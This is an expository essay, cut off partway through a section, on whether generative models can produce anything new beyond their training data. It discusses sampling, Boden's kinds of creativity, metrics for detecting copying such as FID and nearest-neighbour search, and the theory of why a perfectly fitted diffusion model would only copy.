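# Why generative models stay near their training data, and whether this limits novelty

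## What it means for a model to stay near its training data

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new items of the same sort. Image generators, chatbots and programs that propose protein structures are all generative models. They are built to produce outputs that resemble their examples, since someone who asks for a picture of a dog wants something that could pass for a photograph of a dog. Because of this resemblance, people have long doubted whether a program that has learned only to produce things like its training data can make anything new in a sense worth caring about. Whether they are right depends on what "like" and "new" mean, and people who argue about it often switch between several meanings.

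### Generation as sampling

*An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, a set of lecture notes by Holderrieth and Erives (2025), starts with a request for a picture of a dog. Many pictures would do, some better than others, but no single one is best. Holderrieth and Erives therefore treat the request as a probability distribution over all possible images. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of H × W × 3 numbers. The distribution assigns each list a likelihood, which is high if the image looks like a dog and close to zero if it looks like television static. Generating a picture means drawing one at random according to those likelihoods. This approach uses likelihood to measure how good a picture is, which is convenient, but it means that a superb picture unlike any other would count as a poor one.

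The training distribution is the probability distribution from which engineers assume their training examples were independently drawn. Nobody can write it down, and engineers have only a finite set of examples. The empirical distribution puts equal weight on each of those examples and none elsewhere. With 10,000 dog photographs, the empirical distribution gives each one a probability of 1/10,000 and gives zero to a photograph somebody will take tomorrow, but the training distribution gives tomorrow's photograph some weight too.

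Training tries to bring the model's own distribution close to the training distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the mathematics, sets out the standard recipe. Write p_data for the training distribution and p_φ for the model's distribution, where φ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. A common measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over real data of

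log p_data(x) − log p_φ(x).

The first term does not depend on φ, so making the divergence small amounts to making real data as probable as possible under the model. With only N examples x₁, …, x_N available, training minimizes

−(1/N) × [log p_φ(x₁) + … + log p_φ(x_N)].

This formula has no term for items outside the training set and affects them only indirectly. Probabilities must total one, so any probability the model assigns to unseen items reduces the total left for the training examples. This is the simplest form of the pull toward the data. But the formula does not determine where the remaining probability should go. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, calls it a central puzzle that trained models produce new and coherent items at all, since a model that perfectly reproduced its training set would, in a narrow sense, have solved its training problem.

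### The two main families

Language models generate text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. After "all", these are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", and so on. The probability of a longer sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has a probability of about 0.34 and "all your" about 0.07. A user's prompt is text for the model to continue. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Most people use only models that have also had post-training, which is later training on instructions,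 human preferences or rewards.

Diffusion models dominate image, audio and video generation. During training, a program adds random noise to an example, and a network called the denoiser learns to estimate the clean item from the noisy one. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, each of which moves the image toward regions where noisy versions of real data are more probable. The score function, which is the gradient of the log probability of noisy data, gives the direction of that movement, and the denoiser's estimates are used to approximate it. Different random starts lead to different pictures. A text prompt such as "a cat blowing out birthday candles" narrows the distribution to images that fit the words. Holderrieth and Erives also cover flow models, which are closely related but get all their randomness from the starting noise, while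 diffusion models can add a little more at every step.

### Novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, separate two properties that people tend to conflate when they use the word "generalization". Novelty means that an output is not a copy or near-copy of a training example. Fidelity is how well outputs match the quality and statistics of real data.

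Novelty and fidelity are each easy to achieve alone. A program that emits random pixels produces entirely new images, but they have no fidelity and are useless. A program that displays randomly chosen training photographs has high fidelity but no novelty. A useful model needs both, and the training objective does not guarantee this. Marion and Wu point out that, for diffusion models, a model that copies its training data gets the best possible score on that objective.

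Novelty in this sense is easy to achieve. A picture of an ordinary spaniel is novel if the training set contains no picture much like it. People who doubt that generative models can produce anything new usually mean a more demanding kind of novelty.

### New salads and new kinds of salad

A more demanding sense comes from psychology. Jern and Kemp (2013), in *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation*, proposed that people, like generative models, produce new things by sampling from distributions they have learned, and tested the idea in experiments with volunteers. In their running example, a cook has seen three Greek salads and three Caesar salads, and a friend asks for a Greek one. Making it is exemplar generation, the production of a new member of a known category. This takes more knowledge than telling the two kinds apart. If every Greek salad contains olives and no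 Caesar salad does, the cook can tell them apart by the olives alone, but has to know the other ingredients to make a good Greek salad.

Category generation means producing a new category, which then has members of its own. Robert Cobb, who owned the Brown Derby restaurant in Hollywood, did this late one night when he mixed avocado, chopped lettuce, bacon, a hard-boiled egg and whatever else he had on hand, creating what became the Cobb salad.

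Jern and Kemp describe both acts with the same mathematics. If θ stands for the properties that define a category, the probability of inventing a category and then a member of it is

p(new category and new member) = p(member | θ) × p(θ | salads seen so far).

The cook learns what each known category is like, works out what they have in common, draws a new θ that shares those features, and then draws a salad from it. If two known categories are bell curves with different centres and the same width, a new category will be a bell curve of about that width with its centre somewhere else. So a sampler can create a new category, at least in principle, if it has learned a distribution over categories as well as over their members. The new category still has to belong to the same family, so the cook can create a new kind of salad but not an unrelated category, such as a set of somebody's favourite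 colours.

The same paper describes two simple ways to produce a new member, which stay near the data in different ways. One is to sample each part separately, as if rolling a weighted die for a salad's greens, another for its vegetable and a third for its protein. A salad of arugula, squash and tofu might resemble no earlier salad as a whole, although every ingredient is familiar. The other is to copy a remembered example and tweak it, so the results are always close to a particular example. If the examples are points in a space, this amounts to placing a small bell curve on each one and sampling from the sum.

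### Four claims that people run together

The statement that generative models "only" reproduce their training data can mean at least four things.

| Claim | In the salad case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs are copies | The cook serves a salad already on the list | An output with no close match in the training data |
| Outputs recombine familiar parts | Every ingredient comes from some earlier salad | An output with a part found nowhere in the training data |
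| Outputs are new members of known categories | The cook makes a Greek salad that nobody has made before | Outputs that are copies, or that fit no known category |
| Outputs never found a new category or method | The cook never comes up with a Cobb salad | A single output that does |

Showing that a model recombines familiar parts does not show that it can never create a new category. The Cobb salad, for example, is made of familiar ingredients and is also a new category. The claim about recombination also needs to specify how large the parts are. Every English novel recombines the same 26 letters, and this does not make novels unoriginal. It would be a far more serious criticism to say that all of a model's sentences, or all of its plots, come from earlier books.

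Whether something counts as a new member or a new category also depends on the level of classification. A Cobb salad is a new category of salad, but it is also one more member of the category "salads". Anyone who reports whether a model has produced a new category has to say which level they mean.

The claims also need not hold for all of a system's outputs. Pham observes that image models that can reproduce near-exact copies of training pictures also produce pictures that are not in the training data, and that language models that can reproduce passages verbatim also solve tasks for which they had few examples or none. It is therefore more useful to ask how often models copy, and under what conditions. But the claim that models never produce new categories or methods is universal, so one clear counterexample refutes it, while a long run of failures only makes it more plausible.

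### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew similar distinctions, though she didn't have this kind of generative model in mind. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable, and describes three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when Macbeth speaks of sleep as someone knitting up a torn sleeve. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thought, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, and produces ideas that the style's rules allow but nobody had reached. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and his proposal led to a new branch of chemistry.

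In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares exploration to leaving the motorway and finding a village that was already on the map. Transformation is more like re-routing the motorway. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, recasts the scheme as search operations. A program can change where it gets its building blocks, change the candidate solution while keeping the rules, or change the rules for which solutions are allowed.

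In Boden's terms, copying is not creative at all, recombination is combinational creativity, and exploration typically produces new members of known categories. The fourth claim, that models cannot produce new categories or methods, roughly denies them transformational creativity. The fit is loose, since Cobb founded a category by combination alone. Boden also concedes that exploration and transformation have no clear border, because any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. Some theorists hold that transformation is just exploration at a higher level. Jern and Kemp similarly treat category generation as sampling at a higher level.

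Boden also observes that most of what professional artists and scientists do is exploratory. Even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces that rare moments of transformation had opened. A model that could only produce new members of known categories would therefore share a limit with most skilled human work. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to knitting has had a creative idea, although Shakespeare had it first. Boden adds that the child deserves less credit if an adult has been steering the conversation and has already mentioned sleep or knitting. For a model, the closest equivalent to an idea being new to a person is its absence from the training data, and a detailed prompt can steer the model as the adult steers the child.

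Boden expected combination to be the hardest of the three for computers, because programs in 2009 could pair ideas endlessly but lacked the world knowledge to tell an apt pairing from a pointless one. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge, but they still do some kinds of combination better than others. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gave 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, random pairs such as a blue whale and a mattress. On average, the models did 10 to 16 percentage points better at finding associations and analogies between the two than at blending them into a coherent idea. Outputs that recombine familiar parts can therefore vary considerably in how well they combine them.

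### Why training by imitation does not settle the matter

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021) raises a modern version of this worry: generative deep learning aims to produce synthetic data that resemble real data as closely as possible, whereas creativity involves novelty and diversity. The tension is real, but whether training a model to imitate makes it incapable of novelty depends on what it imitates. A model that perfectly imitated the empirical distribution would only copy its training examples, while one that perfectly imitated the training distribution, from which those examples were drawn, would produce mostly items that nobody has made, because the possible photographs of dogs, for example, far outnumber the ones people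 have taken.

Linguists had this argument before image generators existed. In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared the sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would rule both out on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that this conclusion rests on an unstated assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to whatever it has not seen. The empirical distribution, which only records how often each sequence occurred, does this, but models that smooth their estimates reserve some probability for unseen events, and a method for doing so was in print by 1953.

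Pereira then built a very simple model of that kind from newspaper text. It predicts each word from the one before by way of 16 hidden word classes:

p(next word | current word) = sum over classes c of p(next word | c) × p(c | current word).

The model can give a reasonable probability to a pair of words that never appeared side by side in its training data, if the first word tends to lead to a class of words in which the second is common. Under this model, Chomsky's grammatical sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal.

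This shows that an unseen sentence need not be impossible under a model. It is weaker evidence that models can produce new categories, since the sentence belongs to a very old one, grammatical English. The ratio also only compares the two strings, and both may be so improbable that the model would never produce either. Standard language models give every token some probability at every step, so every possible text has a nonzero chance of appearing, including proofs nobody has written, along with a much larger amount of gibberish. The important questions are how much probability falls on new items that are also good, and whether anyone can pick those items out.

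The argument from imitation still gives some reason to expect that models will rarely produce new categories. If people seldom create new categories, a faithful sample of their work will seldom contain one, and a model will have few examples to learn from. Post-training complicates this argument, because a model rewarded for correct answers is no longer only imitating.

The evidence therefore has to show which of the four claims holds for which systems. The answer could differ between an image model trained on a few hundred faces, a base language model, and a post-trained model whose answers go through a proof checker. Testing even the simplest claim, that outputs are copies, requires first deciding how similar an output must be to a training example to count as a copy.

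## How distance from the training data is measured

The most direct way to compare two images is to subtract each pixel value in one from the matching value in the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. An exact copy has a distance of zero, but a slightly shifted copy can be further from the original than an unrelated picture is.

### A shifted copy

Euclidean distance between pixel values can rank a plain grey image as closer to a training image than a shifted copy of that image is. For example, a training image might be a single row of eight pixels, alternately black (0) and white (1): 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1. Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0. Every pixel now differs by 1, so the distance is √8, or about 2.83, the largest possible for images of this size. A plain grey row, with every pixel at 0.5, is only about 1.41 from the original.

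We can instead describe each row by its average brightness and the number of times neighbouring pixels switch between dark and light. The original and the shifted copy are then both (0.5, 7), so the distance between them is zero. The grey row is (0.5, 0), which is 7 away from both.

The same thing happens with photographs. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, cropped the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection. They then moved the cropping window diagonally, one pixel at a time, and searched the original crops for the nearest match to each shifted crop. In the examples they show, a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different photograph the nearest match, although the shifted crop looked almost unchanged. A larger training set makes this more likely. A model that stored shifted training images would therefore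 pass a check based on pixel distance.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often frame the debate about novelty in geometrical terms, asking whether a model only interpolates between its training examples or can extrapolate beyond them. The usual definition of these terms relies on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the examples, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new item counts as an interpolation if it falls inside the hull and an extrapolation if it falls outside.

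This works on paper but breaks down in high dimension, where almost every new item is outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of N earlier points goes to zero if N is below

2^(d/2) / d.

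For d = 100 this is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so this figure is a rough minimum. With fewer examples, a new point has almost no chance of landing inside. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, for which the formula gives a number with 459 digits.

A simpler calculation helps show why. Suppose that 100 independent measurements describe each item and that there are 1,000 training items. The chance that a new item has the highest or lowest value so far on a given measurement is 2/1,001, or about 0.2 percent. The chance that this happens on at least one of the 100 measurements is about 18 percent, and any such item is outside the hull. The hull's slanted sides exclude many more.

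Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues passed photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, through a trained network and kept a random selection of the numbers it computed for each. With 10 of these numbers, 90 percent of the test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. The share dropped to 26 percent with 20 numbers and to about 1 percent with 30.

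An ordinary new photograph of a dog therefore counts as extrapolation, and so does television static. The average of two training photographs counts as interpolation, though it looks like a double exposure and resembles no real picture. If there are fewer training photographs than pixel values, the hull is flat, and adding a trace of random noise to a copy of a training photograph pushes it outside. Whether an image is inside or outside the hull is therefore almost no help in judging whether it is a copy.

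Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that whether test samples lie inside the hull of the training samples depends on the space. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, most of them do. But even there, a network's accuracy was more strongly related to the test samples' closeness to the training set than to whether they were inside the hull. This is a good reason to measure closeness directly instead of using the hull, in a space where distance is meaningful.

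### The nearest training example

Distance between images can be measured by using a trained network to turn each image into a list of features. A common choice for finding copies is SSCD, which represents each image with 512 numbers. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD for content moderation. The network is trained to give similar lists to altered versions of the same image and well-separated lists to different images.

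To check a generated image, a researcher computes its list x, compares it with the lists a₁, …, a_N of all the training images, and keeps the best match:

S(x) = the largest value, over all i, of (x · a_i) / (|x| × |a_i|).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The image counts as a copy if S(x) is above a chosen cut-off.

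Researchers disagree about the cut-off. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) looked for copying among images that scored above 0.5, and Marion and Wu set the line at 0.6. *MONET* (2026), an image dataset without duplicates, used 0.75, the level SSCD's developers recommend. On a standard benchmark, about 90 percent of the pairs above that level are copies. Even high scores can mislead. In *MONET*, pictures made from the same template scored above 0.9, although their data and titles were completely different. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), a follow-up by Somepalli's group, some images scored high only because their textures were simple.

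A fixed cut-off also means different things for different subjects, because images of some subjects, such as theatre curtains, look much alike. Across 100 ImageNet classes, Somepalli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between how alike the training images in a class were and how close a model's outputs came to them. Curtains, peacocks and bananas ranked near the top, and sea lions and shopping carts near the bottom.

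They therefore calibrated the measure against the data. They took a random sample of training images and measured how similar each was to its closest match among the other training images. This baseline shows how alike two different examples normally are. Generated images that score above it are closer to the training images than the training images are to one another. Images from a model trained on 300 celebrity faces scored far above the baseline, while for a model trained on the full dataset the two sets of scores largely overlapped. Duplicates in the training data can distort the comparison, since they raise the baseline and make copying look normal.

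In *Generative AI in Turbulence*, Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026) describe the same calibration for simulated fluid flows. They warn that a model can do well on some properties of a flow and badly on others, especially fine detail. The result therefore depends on which features the researcher compares.

Comparing whole images also tends to miss copied parts. Suppose that a generated picture contains a car from one training photograph and a tree from another. Ideally it would be close to both. But ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

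d(car photo, tree photo) ≤ d(car photo, generated) + d(generated, tree photo).

If the generated picture were close to both photographs, the photographs would have to be close to each other, although they have nothing in common. A detector that correctly places them far apart must therefore place the generated picture far from at least one of them. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting each list of features into chunks, comparing the lists chunk by chunk and keeping the best match.

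A search can also miss copies if it covers only part of the training data. The same researchers compared outputs of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, with 12 million of the more than 2 billion images it was trained on. One output reproduced *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the part they searched. A count of copies from a partial search will therefore usually be too low. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue in *SolidMark* that existing measures have biases that vary with the dataset and are poor at determining whether a model has memorized a particular image.

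### Fréchet Inception Distance

Image models are more often ranked by a measure that compares whole sets of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It takes three steps:

1. Pass the real and the generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and record 2,048 features for each image.
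2. For each set, compute the average μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together.
3. Treat each set as a bell curve with that average and covariance, and compute

FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + trace(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^(1/2)),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better.

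When Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to images, FID rose steadily as the damage got worse. But you can't tell what is wrong from the score alone, because a model that makes unrealistic pictures and one that makes good pictures with little variety can get the same FID.

FID also depends heavily on the Inception features. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues had more than 1,000 people judge images from 41 models. People generally found the diffusion models' images the most realistic, but generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, often had better FIDs. On a dataset of faces, the parts of the image that most affected FID were typically outside the face. Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without class labels.

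Even with better features, FID would still be limited by using only averages and covariances. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, treated random batches of real ImageNet training photographs as if a model had generated them, and computed each batch's FID against the full training set of 1.2 million. A batch of 10,000, less than 1 percent of the data, had an FID of 4.13, and one of 50,000 had 0.85. Either score would normally count as very strong, so a program that only displayed a small sample of its training photographs would look like an excellent generator.

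### Why a test set does not help

In most of machine learning, people look for memorization by comparing a model's results on the training data with its results on a test set, which is data from the same source that the model never saw. But even a model that copies its training images usually doesn't have a much better FID against them than against the test images. Marion and Wu again use the triangle inequality to explain why.

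FID is a squared distance, so let d be its square root. Write G for the generated images. The detour rule gives

d(G, test) ≤ d(G, train) + d(train, test),

and the same holds with "train" and "test" swapped. Together these mean that d(G, train) and d(G, test) can differ by at most d(train, test). Both sets come from the same distribution, so if they are large, that distance is small. Suppose that the FID between them is 0.01, which makes d(train, test) equal to 0.1. A model with an FID of 25 against the training set has d(G, train) = 5. Its distance from the test set must then be between 4.9 and 5.1, so its test FID is between about 24 and 26.

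A program that outputs the training set itself has a training FID of 0 and a test FID of 0.01. A fresh set of real photographs of the same size would get about the same test FID, so test FID alone can't distinguish copies of the training data from new photographs.

With small sets the limit is looser, so a visible gap is possible in principle. But when Marion and Wu trained models on parts of CIFAR-10, they saw little or no gap, even as the models went from making new pictures to making copies.

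### Precision and recall

Precision and recall split FID's single number in two. Vashist and colleagues describe the standard method. Around each real image, in feature space, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images. Do the same for the generated images. Then

precision = the share of generated images that fall inside a ball around some real image,

recall = the share of real images that fall inside a ball around some generated image.

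Low precision suggests that generated images are unrealistic, and low recall suggests that they lack variety. But a real image far from the others gets a large ball. Suppose that four real images have feature values of 0, 1, 2 and 10, and that k is 1. The first three have balls of radius 1, but the last is 8 away from its nearest neighbour, so its ball runs from 2 to 18. A generated image at 17 therefore counts as realistic, although it is 7 away from the nearest real image.

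This matters in practice. When Vashist and colleagues added more and more noise to 5,000 photographs, precision stayed at 1.00 throughout, although the damage was plain to see. They propose dropping the balls and using the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one as a measure of fidelity, and the average distance in the other direction as a measure of coverage. They call this Chamfer distance. In their test with batches of real photographs, coverage improved as the batches grew, as it should, but recall did not:

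| Real photographs in the batch | FID (lower is better) | Recall (higher is better) | Chamfer coverage (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 0.52 | 10.57 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 0.49 | 9.90 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 9.56 |

Neither method penalizes copying. An exact copy of a real image is at the centre of a ball, so it counts toward precision, and its Chamfer distance is zero, the best possible. Images very close to a training image therefore score well, although a search for copies would flag them.

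### The data-copying test

Knowing how close a good new image should be to the training set helps separate copying from quality. Real images held out of training can provide that standard. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) introduces a test based on this idea, which uses the training set, n held-out images and m generated images.

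First, find the distance from each held-out image and each generated image to its nearest training image. Then compare every generated image with every held-out one, and let U be the number of pairs in which the generated image is the further of the two from the training set. If the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, this should happen about half the time, so U should be close to mn/2. A much lower count means that the outputs are suspiciously close to the training data. To judge how surprising the count is, compute

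Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

With 1,000 images of each kind, there are a million pairs. If the generated image is further away in only 430,000 of them, Z is about −5.4, which would almost never happen by chance. A strongly positive Z means the outputs are too far from the data, so the model fits poorly.

A model can do both at once in different regions of the feature space. Meehan and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits and found a Z of −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another. They therefore divide the space into cells by grouping similar training images, compute Z in each cell, and average the results into a score called C_T, giving more weight to cells with more held-out images.

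The test measures both kinds of image against the same training set, which avoids a problem that *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) describes. A simpler check, comparing an output's distance to the training set with its distance to the held-out set, can mislead when the sets differ in size. Researchers often train on 80 percent of their data and hold out 20 percent, which makes the training set four times as dense, so its nearest member tends to be closer even if the model copies nothing. For points scattered evenly over a flat surface, four times the density halves the expected distance to the nearest point.

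The C_T test judges a whole batch and does not pick out individual copies. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that the grouping may fail to isolate the regions where a model copies, in which case copying in one region and poor fit in another average out. Stein and colleagues found a more worrying problem when they checked C_T against known copies in the outputs of CIFAR-10 models. For most feature spaces, the score moved in the right direction as copying increased. But it hardly changed when they replaced the training set with test images, which the models could not have memorized, so something other than copying must have been driving it. They suspect that C_T mostly reflects shrinking variety. They recommend searching for copies directly with a calibrated form of pixel distance, although this is laborious and needs tuning.

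### Word sequences

Measures for text can compare exact sequences instead of pixels. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens, and the simplest form of n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in a reference corpus. Looking them up is difficult when the corpus has trillions of tokens.

Infini-gram, a corpus search program, does this with a sorted index called a suffix array. For the corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the index covers the six strings that run from each word to the end, in alphabetical order: "cat sat on the mat", "mat", "on the mat", "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat", "the mat". Sorting puts strings that begin with the same words next to each other. To count how often "the" occurs, the program finds the first and last strings that begin with it by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. The index stores only the starting position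 of each string, not the string itself. In a corpus of 4.2 trillion tokens, finding either end takes about 42 halvings.

These counts also give a graded measure, which Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, used to study creative writing. For each word in a text, take the longest run of words just before it that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and compute

P(word) = count(run followed by word) / count(run).

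If "thanks for all the" occurs 1,000 times and "fish" comes next in 200 of them, the probability P of "fish" is 0.2. If "thanks for all the" never occurs, the program drops the first word and looks for "for all the" instead. The perplexity of a phrase of N words is (P₁ × … × P_N)^(−1/N), where P₁ to P_N are the probabilities of its words. Phrases made of rare sequences have high perplexity.

Rare word sequences are often bad writing. Saakyan and colleagues had 26 professional writers rate phrases from human and machine fiction. Novel phrases were more likely to be creative, but when a phrase ranked in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, the writers still rejected it about 91 percent of the time, because it made no sense, did not fit the passage or did not seem original. One writer also judged "that's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative in context, although its word sequences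 are common.

### Meaning

The other weakness of n-grams is that they miss paraphrases. Suppose the corpus is the single sentence "The committee postponed the vote because three members were ill," and a model writes "With three of its members sick, the panel put off voting." None of the ten word pairs in the new sentence occurs in the old one, so it counts as 100 percent novel when measured by word pairs, although it reports the same event.

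Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. A network called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that mean similar things. If φ(y) is the list for an output y, its semantic novelty is

the smallest value, over all corpus passages p, of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(p)).

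If the two committee sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.9, the paraphrase would have a novelty of only 0.1.

To apply this to a whole training corpus, Davydov and colleagues split the corpus into passages of 512 tokens and retrieve the 100 closest to each output. They then cut the output and these passages into smaller pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and use a more precise model to find the best match for each piece.

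The raw similarities are hard to interpret because the search favours short documents and some subjects are more repetitive than others. To adjust for this, the model's scores are divided by the median score of human writing that is not in the corpus and has been through the same process. If human pieces have a median similarity of 0.80 and a model's piece scores 0.88, its calibrated score is 1.1, meaning it is closer to the corpus than human writing on similar material usually is. The human scores serve as a baseline, as comparisons between training images do.

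Nonsense still counts as novel, because no sensible passage is close to it. Davydov and colleagues deal with this in some of their tests by keeping only correct answers. The opposite error, counting something new as familiar, is harder to deal with. Changing the last word of the committee sentence, so that three members were armed, leaves eight of its nine word pairs in the corpus. An embedding model may well place the two sentences close together, since both are about a committee that postponed a vote, yet their meanings are very different. A proof with one new step, or a known molecule with one atom changed, could look just as familiar.

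## Theory: why a perfect fit would only copy

A diffusion model that fitted its training set perfectly could only produce copies of its training examples. The proof is short and applies to any finite training set. Anything new in a diffusion model's output must therefore come from an imperfect fit. A theory of novelty has to explain why the imperfections of trained networks so often produce good images instead of noise.

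### The ideal score

Take N training examples a₁, …, a_N and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in them. Each example spreads out into a bell-shaped cloud centred on itself. The density of the noisy data is the average of these clouds, which statisticians call a mixture of Gaussians:

p_σ(x) = (1/N) × [g(x − a₁) + … + g(x − a_N)],

where g is a bell curve of width σ. A diffusion model needs the gradient of log p_σ(x). For a single cloud centred on a, this gradient is (a − x)/σ², a pull from x toward a. For the mixture, it is a weighted average of the N pulls:

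ideal score at x = [w₁(a₁ − x) + … + w_N(a_N − x)] / σ²,

w_i = exp(−|x − a_i|²/2σ²) / [the sum of the same expression over all N examples].

The weight w_i is the probability that the noisy item x started out as example a_i. The weights add up to one, so the ideal denoiser's estimate, w₁a₁ + … + w_N a_N, is a weighted average of training examples. Subtracting x from this estimate and dividing by σ² gives the ideal score.

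Training doesn't give the network this formula, and only penalizes the squared distance between the denoiser's estimate and the clean original. Several originals could have led to the same noisy image, so the estimate with the smallest average squared error is their weighted mean. In *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) describe the general case, in which the network is fitted to a random target whose average, given the noisy input, is the score function. When the originals come from a finite training set, that average is the ideal score.

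### How a sample ends up on one example

At high noise the weights are nearly equal, and the denoiser's estimate is close to the average of the whole training set. As the noise falls, small differences in distance produce large differences in weight. If the squared distances from x to two training images differ by 2, the nearer image has 2.7 times the weight of the other at σ = 1, 55 times at σ = 0.5, and about 72 billion times at σ = 0.2.

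*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes the result as a feedback loop. As a sample gets closer to a training example, that example gets more weight and pulls the sample more strongly. Soon one example has nearly all the weight, and the sample moves straight to it.

The smallest case has two training points on a line, at −1 and +1. Most of the terms in the weights cancel, and the ideal denoiser becomes

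(e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²).

For a noisy point at x = 0.3, a little closer to +1 than to −1, this gives:

| Noise σ | Weight of +1 | Weight of −1 | Ideal denoiser's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000003 | 0.9999994 |

If the sampler adds no further noise, a point at 0.3 when σ = 0.5 moves to 0.71 at σ = 0.2, 0.86 at σ = 0.1 and 0.99 at σ = 0.01. Every positive point ends at +1 and every negative point ends at −1. A point at exactly zero would stay there, but a random start has no chance of landing on it.

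Adding fresh randomness at every step does not prevent copying. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, find that this version of the process amounts to looking up the nearest training example as the noise vanishes. Stopping before all the noise is gone does not prevent copying either, because the samples then have the density p_σ, so each is a training example with some noise left on it.

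Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in a diffusion model must come from its failure to reach its training objective. Most ways of failing produce useless output, so the theory also has to explain which failures produce originality. Kamb and Ganguli look for them in two restrictions built into many image networks, locality and equivariance. Other researchers look at when training stops. A third possible explanation is simpler and applies even to small networks without built-in locality or equivariance.

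### Smoothing the score

In the two-point example, the ideal score at low noise is close to (+1 − x)/σ² to the right of zero and (−1 − x)/σ² to the left. At σ = 0.2, it therefore jumps from about −25 to about +25 in a narrow strip around zero. A network needs a very steep slope to reproduce this jump, but training does little to correct errors there because only about one in 4,300 noisy examples falls between −0.3 and 0.3 at this noise level.

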